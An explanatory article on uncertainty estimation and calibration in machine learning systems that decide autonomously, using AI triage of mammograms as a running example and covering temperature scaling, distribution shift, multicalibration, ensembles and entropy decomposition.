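# Uncertainty Estimation and Self-Assessed Coverage in Machine Learning Systems That Decide Autonomously

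## What a system must know about its own limits

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning gives each prediction a measure of how far it may be wrong. A machine learning model is a program that uses examples, instead of rules a programmer wrote, to learn how to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a diagnosis. All such models make mistakes, and for many uses it is enough to know their average error rate. A system that acts on its own predictions also needs an estimate of how likely its prediction for the present case is to be wrong, and a check on whether the model applies to that kind of case at all.

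Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, describe the task as building accurate "self-assessment" mechanisms for models. The estimates of uncertainty and coverage are calculations, not introspection, and either can be wrong, just as the prediction can. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, point out that autonomous systems generally have no built-in means of reasoning about their own competence, so designers have to add it.

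### One case through the loop

Breast cancer screening illustrates the problem. In many countries, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and nearly all the women are healthy. An automated reader could clear the plainly normal exams and pass the rest to a doctor. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), compared this arrangement with ordinary double reading for 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the rate of callbacks for more tests also rose by 14.8%.

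In one woman's exam, the input is a set of X-ray images and data on the scanner that made them. The model's prediction is "no cancer", and the uncertainty estimate is the chance that this is wrong, say 1 in 2,000. The scope check compares the exam with the cases on which the developers tested the model. It checks whether the scanner is familiar, all the views are present, and the images resemble the earlier ones. If both results are within the limits that the clinic set beforehand, the decision is to report the exam as normal; otherwise a doctor reads it. The outcome is whether the woman stays healthy or a cancer appears, perhaps years later, and only that can show whether the estimates were any good.

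Real products often combine several of these steps into a single score, which serves as both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate. Robots and driverless cars continuously repeat much the same loop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides this loop into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

### Two images, two different problems

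Suppose the reader receives an image that is blurred because the woman moved. The scanner is familiar, and clinics produce enough blurred images for the developers to have measured how often the model errs on them. The prediction is more likely than usual to be wrong, but the model can still judge images of this kind. Estimating the likelihood of error may take information that the prediction itself does not use. Kläs (2018) observes in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that knowing an image has low resolution does not help a model recognise an object, so training tends to discard that information, although low resolution is a good sign that the answer may be wrong.

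A perfectly sharp image can still come from a make of scanner that hardly appeared in training. Something like this happened in Switzerland, where Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial product on 22,673 past mammograms from three makes of scanner. The product scores each exam from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious exams. An executive of the product's manufacturer said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The median score was 10 on Siemens images and 8 on GE images, but 3 on Philips images. With a threshold of 23 for all three makes, the software flagged 67 of 74 cancers on Siemens images and 19 of 21 on GE images, but only 23 of 35 on Philips images, where radiologists had caught 33.

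An unreliable score of 3 looks exactly like a confident score for a healthy breast. Lowering the threshold to 16 for the Philips machine raised the number of cancers detected to 27 of 35, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The sample of 35 cancers is small. Blum and colleagues favour thin training data as the explanation but could not prove it, and differences in image processing could also be to blame.

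An error rate that developers measured on Siemens exams applies only to Siemens exams. Kläs accordingly holds that a statistical guarantee on a model's uncertainty lasts only while the model stays within its intended range. Outside that range the model may still be right, as the software was about most of the Philips cancers, but there is no longer evidence for the stated error rate. This is a reason to estimate the effects of input quality and scope separately. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) does so, with one component for input quality and another for the probability that the model is outside its scope. Whether a problem concerns quality or scope depends on what the developers tested, so blur from a failing detector would also raise the question of scope if it were far worse than anything in the test data.

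### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers also sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More training data could reduce the second but would not remove the first. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word.

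The usual mathematical version measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero when the answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. Let Y be the answer, D the training data and J the hidden facts that the model is trying to learn. Then, on average:

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew J. The other term, the mutual information between J and Y, is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much we would learn about the answer from knowing J.

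Under this scheme, the uncertainty from the blur is mainly aleatoric and the uncertainty from the unfamiliar scanner is mainly epistemic, but the classification depends on what one is prepared to change. More training images will not restore the detail lost to blur, but a second exposure of the same breast would. Similarly, Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accordingly treats the distinction as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining", and adds another kind of uncertainty, about whether the chosen variables and categories are adequate.

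Whether more data could reduce epistemic uncertainty also depends on which data is added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Every training case comes from one place, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information about a hidden bit J. The model must then predict a label from a second place, where the label equals J. All of the uncertainty is epistemic by the formula above, yet it stays at exactly one bit however many training cases come from the first place. A single labelled case from the second place removes it. In screening, more Siemens mammograms may do nothing for the Philips problem, while a modest number of labelled Philips mammograms might help a lot. Real scanners have much in common, so the practical case is milder than Young's. But Young also showed that when only a small fraction of the training data comes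 from the second place, the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction.

The definition of epistemic uncertainty is not settled. *Position* (2025) considers a learner who has narrowed a coin's behavior down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under definitions based on disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero under definitions based on how many hypotheses remain. A claim that a product reports "epistemic uncertainty" therefore means little until its makers say how they computed it.

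### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a camera system trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. In concept drift, the right answers change. Kläs gives the example of Germany, which introduced, altered or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

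In screening, shift can come from routine upgrades. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on British exams in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The system recommended recall for 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model, against 6.3% on an older Hologic model, so an unfamiliar machine can raise scores as well as lower them. Such variety is normal. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 British machines and found a range of processing versions, settings and dose levels, but it did not measure their effect on AI results.

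Written conditions of use do not fully solve this. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to work (roads, weather, patients, equipment) its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues distinguish this domain from the part of it that the model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, but a rare European sign is inside it even if the model never learned it. The Philips scanner also looks like something inside the domain that the model had not learned. The manufacturer had licensed the product for all three machines, so a check against the licence would have passed all of those exams.

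### Three meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" has three easily confused uses in this field. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) uses two of them.

In the everyday sense, coverage is the range of cases a model can handle reliably. The clearer word for this is scope.

Statisticians use the word "coverage" for methods that output a set of possible answers instead of one. Set coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. A method with a coverage guarantee satisfies P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − δ, where C(X) is the set for input X and δ is the tolerated error rate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that this guarantee is an average over all inputs. It does not imply the stricter guarantee that would hold for each particular input. For example, set coverage can be 95% across a screening programme but 70% on one seldom-used scanner.

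In work on abstention, coverage means the share of cases that the system decides by itself, or its automation rate. The "accuracy–coverage" trade-off in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) is of this kind. An early mammography study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, put figures on such a trade. If radiologists skipped exams that scored 5 or less on a ten-point scale, they would read 47% fewer exams and never see 7% of those with cancer. With the cut at 2, they would read 17% fewer and miss 1%. (About a quarter of the exams in that collection showed cancer, far more than in real screening, so the workload figures do not carry over directly.)

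A high value on one of these measures implies nothing about the others. For example, a program that clears every exam without analyzing it has an automation rate of 100% but no scope.

### Why the raw score is not enough

Most classifiers output scores that look like probabilities. A neural network's last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Predictions with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

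The usual training objective would reward accurate probabilities if data were unlimited, but a large network can fit nearly all of a finite set of examples and keep pushing its scores towards certainty, with no check against new cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier giving the wrong labels "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with 83% and 88% confidence. Lowering every score is not a general fix. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current vision models tend to score too low on familiar data, where older ones scored too high. The error therefore has to be measured and corrected, which is called calibration.

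The raw score has a deeper fault as a guide to scope, because softmax divides all of its probability among the classes the network has and leaves nothing for "none of these". In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network can be almost certain about inputs unlike any it was trained on. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input moved far enough in almost any direction enters a region that extends forever. There the class scores grow at different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest widens without limit, and softmax converts that gap into a confidence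 approaching 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard repair for overconfidence, does not prevent this.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Still, Hein and colleagues cite reports of high-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, including in medical diagnosis. They also proved that, far from its training data, an older design called the radial basis function network spreads its confidence almost evenly among the classes. The fault therefore comes from a network's design, and not every classifier need have it.

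### Where the subject comes from

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is nearly as old as automatic pattern recognition. Researchers trace it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 worked out when a recognition system should reject an input instead of guessing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the later work into ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, and novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples. A blurred image roughly fits the first category, and an image from an unfamiliar scanner roughly fits the second.

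Chemists who predict a compound's toxicity from its structure came to the question of scope separately. They call the range of compounds for which they trust a model's predictions the model's applicability domain.

Safety engineering contributed the habit of designing with margins, such as the factors of safety that Israelsen and colleagues cite. They also point to the Kalman filter, a decades-old method for tracking something like an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, which computes its own expected error as it runs. They argue that a machine that plans its actions needs further checks, such as checks on the quality of its planning algorithm and on whether its goals match what the user wanted.

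### When no person reviews the result

While a doctor reads every exam, an uncertainty estimate is advice. A bad one can still do harm, and Blum and colleagues warn that a low score may lead a radiologist to dismiss a real finding. But the doctor has the image and can overrule the number. Once the reader clears exams itself, the estimate decides whether anyone looks. Of the 33 Philips cancers that radiologists had found, 12 scored below the shared threshold. Under full automation those 12 women would have received a letter saying that all was well. (The study was a simulation on old exams, and its authors note that leaving radiologists out in this way would be neither ethical nor legal in practice.)

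Sicking and colleagues give the example of a factory that wants to automate as much of its inspection as possible while letting through fewer than 1 defective product in 10,000. To meet that limit, the uncertainty estimate has to be accurate, not just informative, at the point where the system starts deciding without help.

The source of the uncertainty also matters when a system can do something other than answer, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may be irrelevant to someone who has to answer in any case. An automated reader can request a new exposure when the image is blurred. A new exposure would be useless if the scanner is unfamiliar, and the sensible course then is to send the exams to doctors and collect their findings as training data.

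Automation also removes the quickest source of correction, a radiologist who disagrees with the software and exposes a bad estimate the same day. When the software clears an exam, nobody gives a second opinion, and a missed cancer goes unnoticed until symptoms appear or the next screening round finds it. Kelly and colleagues had to follow the women for 39 months to count the cancers in their British exams.

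## Turning model scores into reliable probabilities

A clinic that lets software clear mammograms when the estimated chance of error is below 1 in 2,000 needs that estimate to be accurate. Engineers can measure the error in a classifier's raw scores and often correct most of it with very little computation, as long as new cases resemble the ones they used to fit the correction.

### From logits to probabilities

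Logits are the raw class scores that go into the softmax function. With logits z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class k is:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials of those logits are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to about 63. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The largest probability serves as the model's confidence in its answer.

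Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right class. If the first class is right, the loss here is 0.14. Doubling all three logits raises the top probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02 without changing the predicted class. A network that already classifies its training examples correctly can therefore keep lowering the loss just by enlarging its logits.

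In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the share of wrong answers on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss rose because the network's probabilities became less reliable. Confidence errors were larger in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these choices caused the errors.

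### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the right one and P̂ the confidence. No finite test set can check this at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the test cases into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it.

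The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of cases in bin m, n is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases at 90% confidence and gets 820 right, and another 1,000 at 60% and gets 580 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 8 and 2 points. Each bin holds half the cases, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 5 points.

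Expected calibration error (ECE) is still the most common measure, but its result depends on how one draws the bins. It also counts chance differences between confidence and accuracy as error, because it averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel out. In a bin of 100 cases, a model that reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in the long run will still show an average gap of about 2.4 points. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) used simulated models to show that this bias is worse for better-calibrated models, which makes small improvements hard to trust. The usual version of ECE also checks only the top answer, but a self-driving car that identifies an object as most likely a plastic bag needs an accurate probability that it is a child.

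### Calibrated but useless

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability of an event and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used it to grade uncertainty estimates for traffic sign recognition, and split it into three terms:

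Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Many authors call the last term "reliability", although a lower value is better. In the example above, the event is a correct answer, which happened in 1,400 of 2,000 cases.

- Variance depends only on that overall rate: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall rate. Both bins are 12 points away, which gives 0.0144.
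- Unreliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The gaps of 8 and 2 points give 0.0034.

The Brier score is therefore 0.199, and lower is better.

If the model instead reported 70% for every case, its calibration error would be zero, because 70% of the answers are right. Its resolution would also be zero, so its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the miscalibrated model's. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) calls such predictions "perfectly calibrated but uninformative". If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that reports a 0.7% risk for everyone is calibrated, but it doesn't help a clinic decide which exams a doctor should read.

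A system that decides by itself therefore also needs discrimination, the ability to rank wrong predictions as less certain than right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If right predictions are the positive cases, the AUROC is about 0.64 for the first model and 0.5 for the constant one. Changing the first model's scores from 90% and 60% to 82% and 58% would remove its calibration error but leave the AUROC at 0.64, because the order of the cases stays the same. Recalibration that preserves this order cannot make a score better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

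### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from about 0.87 to 0.67. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability, and a very large one makes all the class probabilities nearly equal.

To find the temperature T, engineers run the trained network once on labelled cases held out from training and record its logits. They then search for the value of T that gives the lowest loss on those cases. This doesn't change the network or its answers, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps the largest logit largest. The search takes a fraction of a second because there is only one number to fit.

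Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and data set, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Before correction, most had an ECE of roughly 4 to 10 points. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 points to 1.3. On one set of news articles, it only about halved the error, from 8.0 to 4.1 points.

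More flexible corrections did not generally do better than temperature scaling. Platt scaling, the older two-class method it is based on, fits a slope and an offset. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Matrix scaling lets every class's logit influence every other's, which requires about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. On the same CIFAR-100 network, it overfitted the held-out images and raised the calibration error to 25.5 points. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration was a single, simple distortion.

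### When the data shifts

All of these tests used new cases of the same kind as the old ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested models on cases that had changed. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also trained a model to predict clicks on advertisements and then replaced a growing share of its input categories at random. The table gives the ECE in points across the distorted versions of each data set.

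| Data | Uncorrected, median | Temperature scaling, median | Uncorrected, upper quartile | Temperature scaling, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 12.7 | 4.9 | 28.8 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 10.2 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| Criteo (advertisement clicks) | 9.7 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

Temperature scaling still helped on the photographs, but a quarter of the CIFAR-10 distortions left errors of 18 points or more. On the click data, it did worse than leaving the scores unadjusted. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better on the photographs, with upper-quartile errors of 11.0 and 5.3 points.

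A temperature fitted to clean images corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on those images. Distortion widens the gap because it lowers accuracy faster than confidence, but the temperature stays the same. Refitting it would take labelled examples of the distorted images, which a system in the field usually lacks.

### Current vision and multimodal models

Later networks did not keep getting more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general tendency for newer or more accurate image models to be worse calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* found still newer models, including ConvNeXt, to be underconfident. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and an ECE of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6.

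Low confidence helped these models under shift. As distortions grew stronger, their accuracy fell towards their confidence and the calibration error shrank. Recalibrating on clean images removed this advantage. For a model called EVA, temperature scaling left the ECE 1.8 points higher than no correction did at the second-strongest level of distortion and 3.4 points higher at the strongest. When the researchers adapted such networks to photographs of skin lesions, however, calibration error rose with distortion, as it had in older models.

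Artificial distortions only approximate real changes in data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including rating breast density on mammograms from unfamiliar scanners. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network trained beforehand on broad data) were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most effective correction was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for calibration, at about a tenth of their number. This worked even for medical images. On five of the eight data sets, however, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images, so an engineer may have to choose which to protect.

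For models that handle both images and text, calibration error depends heavily on the task. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured an average ECE of 4.4 points across ten image datasets for a model with no task-specific training, and 9.1 on the worst of them. On photographs of the retina, *FOCUS* (2026) found that general-purpose multimodal language models had a mean ECE of 44 points when detecting eye damage from diabetes, the same as a model that was always certain but right only 56% of the time. Medical versions had an ECE of 19 points, about the same as ordinary image networks, which is still much too high for automatic decisions without correction.

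### Errors that the average hides

A model can have zero calibration error over a whole population and still be badly calibrated on part of it. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to its answers on 1,000 exams, and 800 of them are right. If 900 exams come from a common scanner and 100 from a rare one, the model could be right on 747 of the first group (83%) and 53 of the second (53%). Its confidence is then 27 points too high for exams from the rare scanner, but a reliability diagram of all 1,000 exams doesn't show this because it plots only their combined accuracy.

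Real models have milder versions of this problem. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts deaths within 30 days among intensive care patients. Its calibration gap was +2.4 points for Black patients and −3.0 points for patients of other or unknown race, and the researchers flagged both groups for recalibration before any use. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel in an overall average, and checking each group's average may still miss some errors. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, predicted and observed totals matched in every race and sex group tested, but the average absolute error was 1.5 points for Black patients and 0.8 to 1.2 for the others. These gaps are small and might not matter if a doctor considers the prediction alongside other information.

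Automatic decisions depend most on extreme scores, which are harder to check. If the software clears 100,000 exams at a stated risk of 1 in 2,000, the expected number of missed cancers is 50. If there are actually 150, the true risk is three times the stated risk, but the difference is only 0.1 percentage points and barely changes the ECE. A small test set would not reveal the error either. Among 2,000 such exams, the expected count is one cancer at the stated risk and three at the true risk, and these are too close to tell apart with any confidence.

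Overconfidence can also be worse for extreme values. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that among models that forecast time series such as demand or temperature, those that were overconfident in general were even more overconfident when forecasting unusually low or high values.

One response is to report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 8 points in the example of 2,000 cases. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests it for risk-averse uses because an average can hide large errors. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves it out because a few cases in a sparse bin can dominate it, and extreme bins are often sparse. For threshold decisions, a more promising measure is the Cutoff Calibration Error, which Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) present in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*. It checks whole intervals of scores, and they show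 that, unlike ECE, it can be estimated from the data available in practice. The exams below the clearing threshold form one such interval, and the clinic needs to know their error rate. Any measure still needs many labelled cases when the tolerated error is tiny.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration asks for calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it out of concern for fairness. They pointed out that a lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group that group's average chance of repaying. The scores would be calibrated for the group, yet its creditworthy members would lose out. Requiring accuracy for every conceivable subgroup would amount to requiring perfect predictions, so they settled on every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can pick out from the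 data, such as "over 60, dense breasts, scanned on model B". Groups may overlap. Within each group S, and at each score v, the actual frequency must lie within a tolerance α of v:

| v − P(Y = 1 | member of S, score = v) | ≤ α

The method searches for a combination of group and score where predictions are off, adjusts them, and repeats until none remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this need not make the original predictions less accurate overall. Their first estimate of the number of labelled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises 64-fold when the tolerance halves, and again when the smallest group is half as large. They then improved on that estimate, but rare groups and tight tolerances still require the most data.

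Writing out the groups by hand is another obstacle. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. Engineers name the features that matter, such as age and country, and decision trees search for regions where the predictions are off. Each round takes the previous round's score as an extra input, and the process stops when results on held-out data no longer improve. In live tests, this method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. It also lowered the ECE for 86% of more than 120 other models. But *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found ordinary isotonic regression a strong baseline, although checks by group usually revealed errors that whole-population checks had missed.

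Tax and colleagues also found that the correction can go wrong at the extremes. The lowest-scoring cases in a sample may, by chance, include no positives, and the trees can then lower the loss by setting the risk there to almost zero. To prevent this, they count each case as p(1 − p), where p is its current score, and don't let the trees split off a region whose total is too small. A thousand cases at a score of 0.5 count as 250, while a thousand at 0.001 count as about one. A low-scoring region therefore needs far more cases before the trees can split it off and set its risk near zero.

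Multicalibration also covers only groups that appear in the labelled data and that the recorded features can identify. If the records leave out the make of scanner, the method can find the error only through another feature that correlates with the make. Its guarantee doesn't extend to exams from a make that is new to the clinic.

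## Measuring disagreement between models

A clinic with no labelled exams from a new make of scanner can still run several models trained on the same data and check whether they agree. Models that fit the training data well should give similar predictions wherever the data determine the answer. They can fit equally well and still differ on other inputs, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

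*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) gives a small example in which networks are trained on four noisy points from a sine curve. Networks that start from different random weights disagree in the gaps between the points, where many curves fit the data.

### Averaging over models

A network's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them. Ordinary training ends with one setting of these numbers. The Bayesian approach considers every possible setting and weights each by how plausible it is given the training data D:

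p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ), the prior, is the plausibility of a setting before seeing any data, and p(D | θ) measures how well that setting predicts the training labels. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior. The prediction for a new input x is then an average over all settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, because p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues describe two classic approximations in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws settings in proportion to their plausibility. It would be exact in the long run, but it takes too long for most deep networks. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight,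 which doubles the number of parameters. The result is wrong to the extent that the true posterior has a different shape.

### Cheaper approximations

A deep ensemble is the simplest substitute. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the predictions. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, five times the memory and five times the computation per prediction. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles had lower calibration errors on distorted photographs than single networks. But a handful of networks is a tiny sample of the plausible weight settings, and all of them share the same design and gaps in their training data.

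Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. If engineers leave it on when the network makes predictions, every pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. Training takes no extra computation if the network already used dropout, but predictions are slow. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) used 50 passes per input in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared with 10 for their ensembles. They also found that the share of units switched off, which the engineer chooses, can have a large effect on the estimate. Because all the passes use the same underlying weights, dropout can miss quite different solutions that another training run would have found.

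A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a multidimensional bell curve around them. The curvature of the loss sets the width of the curve, which is narrow where the data constrain a weight so tightly that a small change raises the loss sharply, and wide where the loss hardly changes. Engineers often apply the method to the last layer only, which needs no retraining and adds little time per prediction because the rest of the network runs once. The method misses any other peaks in the posterior, and the last-layer version also misses uncertainty in the features that the earlier layers extract.

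Distance-aware networks estimate uncertainty without sampling. A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This distance is measured between the network's internal features, not the raw inputs. An ordinary network can map very different inputs to nearly identical features, and then no last layer can distinguish the unfamiliar input. Spectral normalization constrains the earlier layers to prevent this. SNGP requires one modified training run and one pass per prediction, but it can only detect differences that appear as distance in its features.

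### Evidential networks

An evidential network also needs only one pass. It outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. For two classes, this has two positive parameters that work like counts of evidence for each class. The pairs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an average probability of 0.5, but (1, 1) makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, while (100, 100) puts most of the weight near 0.5. The network is supposed to output small counts when it has little evidence about an input.

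The training data contain labels but no information about how wide the distribution should be. If the loss depends only on the average probability, the parameters (1, 1) and (100, 100), which have the same average, do equally well on every example. If the loss is averaged over all the probabilities the distribution allows, a narrower distribution with the same average does better, so training pushes the model toward certainty even when examples are few. Designers therefore add a penalty that keeps the distribution wide, but they choose its strength, so the reported uncertainty partly reflects their choice.

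*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers call evidential deep learning state of the art for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the methods do well on such tasks even though their uncertainty estimates are poor. They suggest adding a measure of model uncertainty, but the extra computation this takes removes some of the method's main advantage.

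Evidential networks have done poorly in recent tests. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet. The two evidential methods were worse than a single ordinary network at choosing when to abstain, and were among the worst at detecting very unfamiliar images. In an earlier ImageNet benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found evidential networks considerably better than the rest at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this advantage disappeared among networks of similar accuracy.

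### Splitting the entropy

With several predictions for the same input, engineers can estimate the aleatoric and epistemic terms of the entropy formula, using the choice of model in place of the hidden facts J. For M models with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average prediction p̄, the split is:

H(p̄) = (1/M) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part. The mutual information, I, estimates the epistemic part and is zero when all the models give the same probabilities.

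Suppose four models each estimate the probability that an exam shows cancer:

| Four estimates | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The average is 0.5 in both rows, so the average alone would hide the difference between them. In the top row, the models all rate the exam as ambiguous. In the bottom row, each model makes a fairly confident prediction, but two of them must be badly wrong.

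*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this split standard for abstention and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises a proof that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. For example, if a learner finds every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, but it is 1 bit if the learner knows the coin lands either always heads or always tails and finds the two equally plausible. An alternative is to split the variance, which in the table's bottom row divides a total of 0.25 into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. The top row still gets an epistemic value of zero, even if all four models predict 0.5 only because they have learned nothing.

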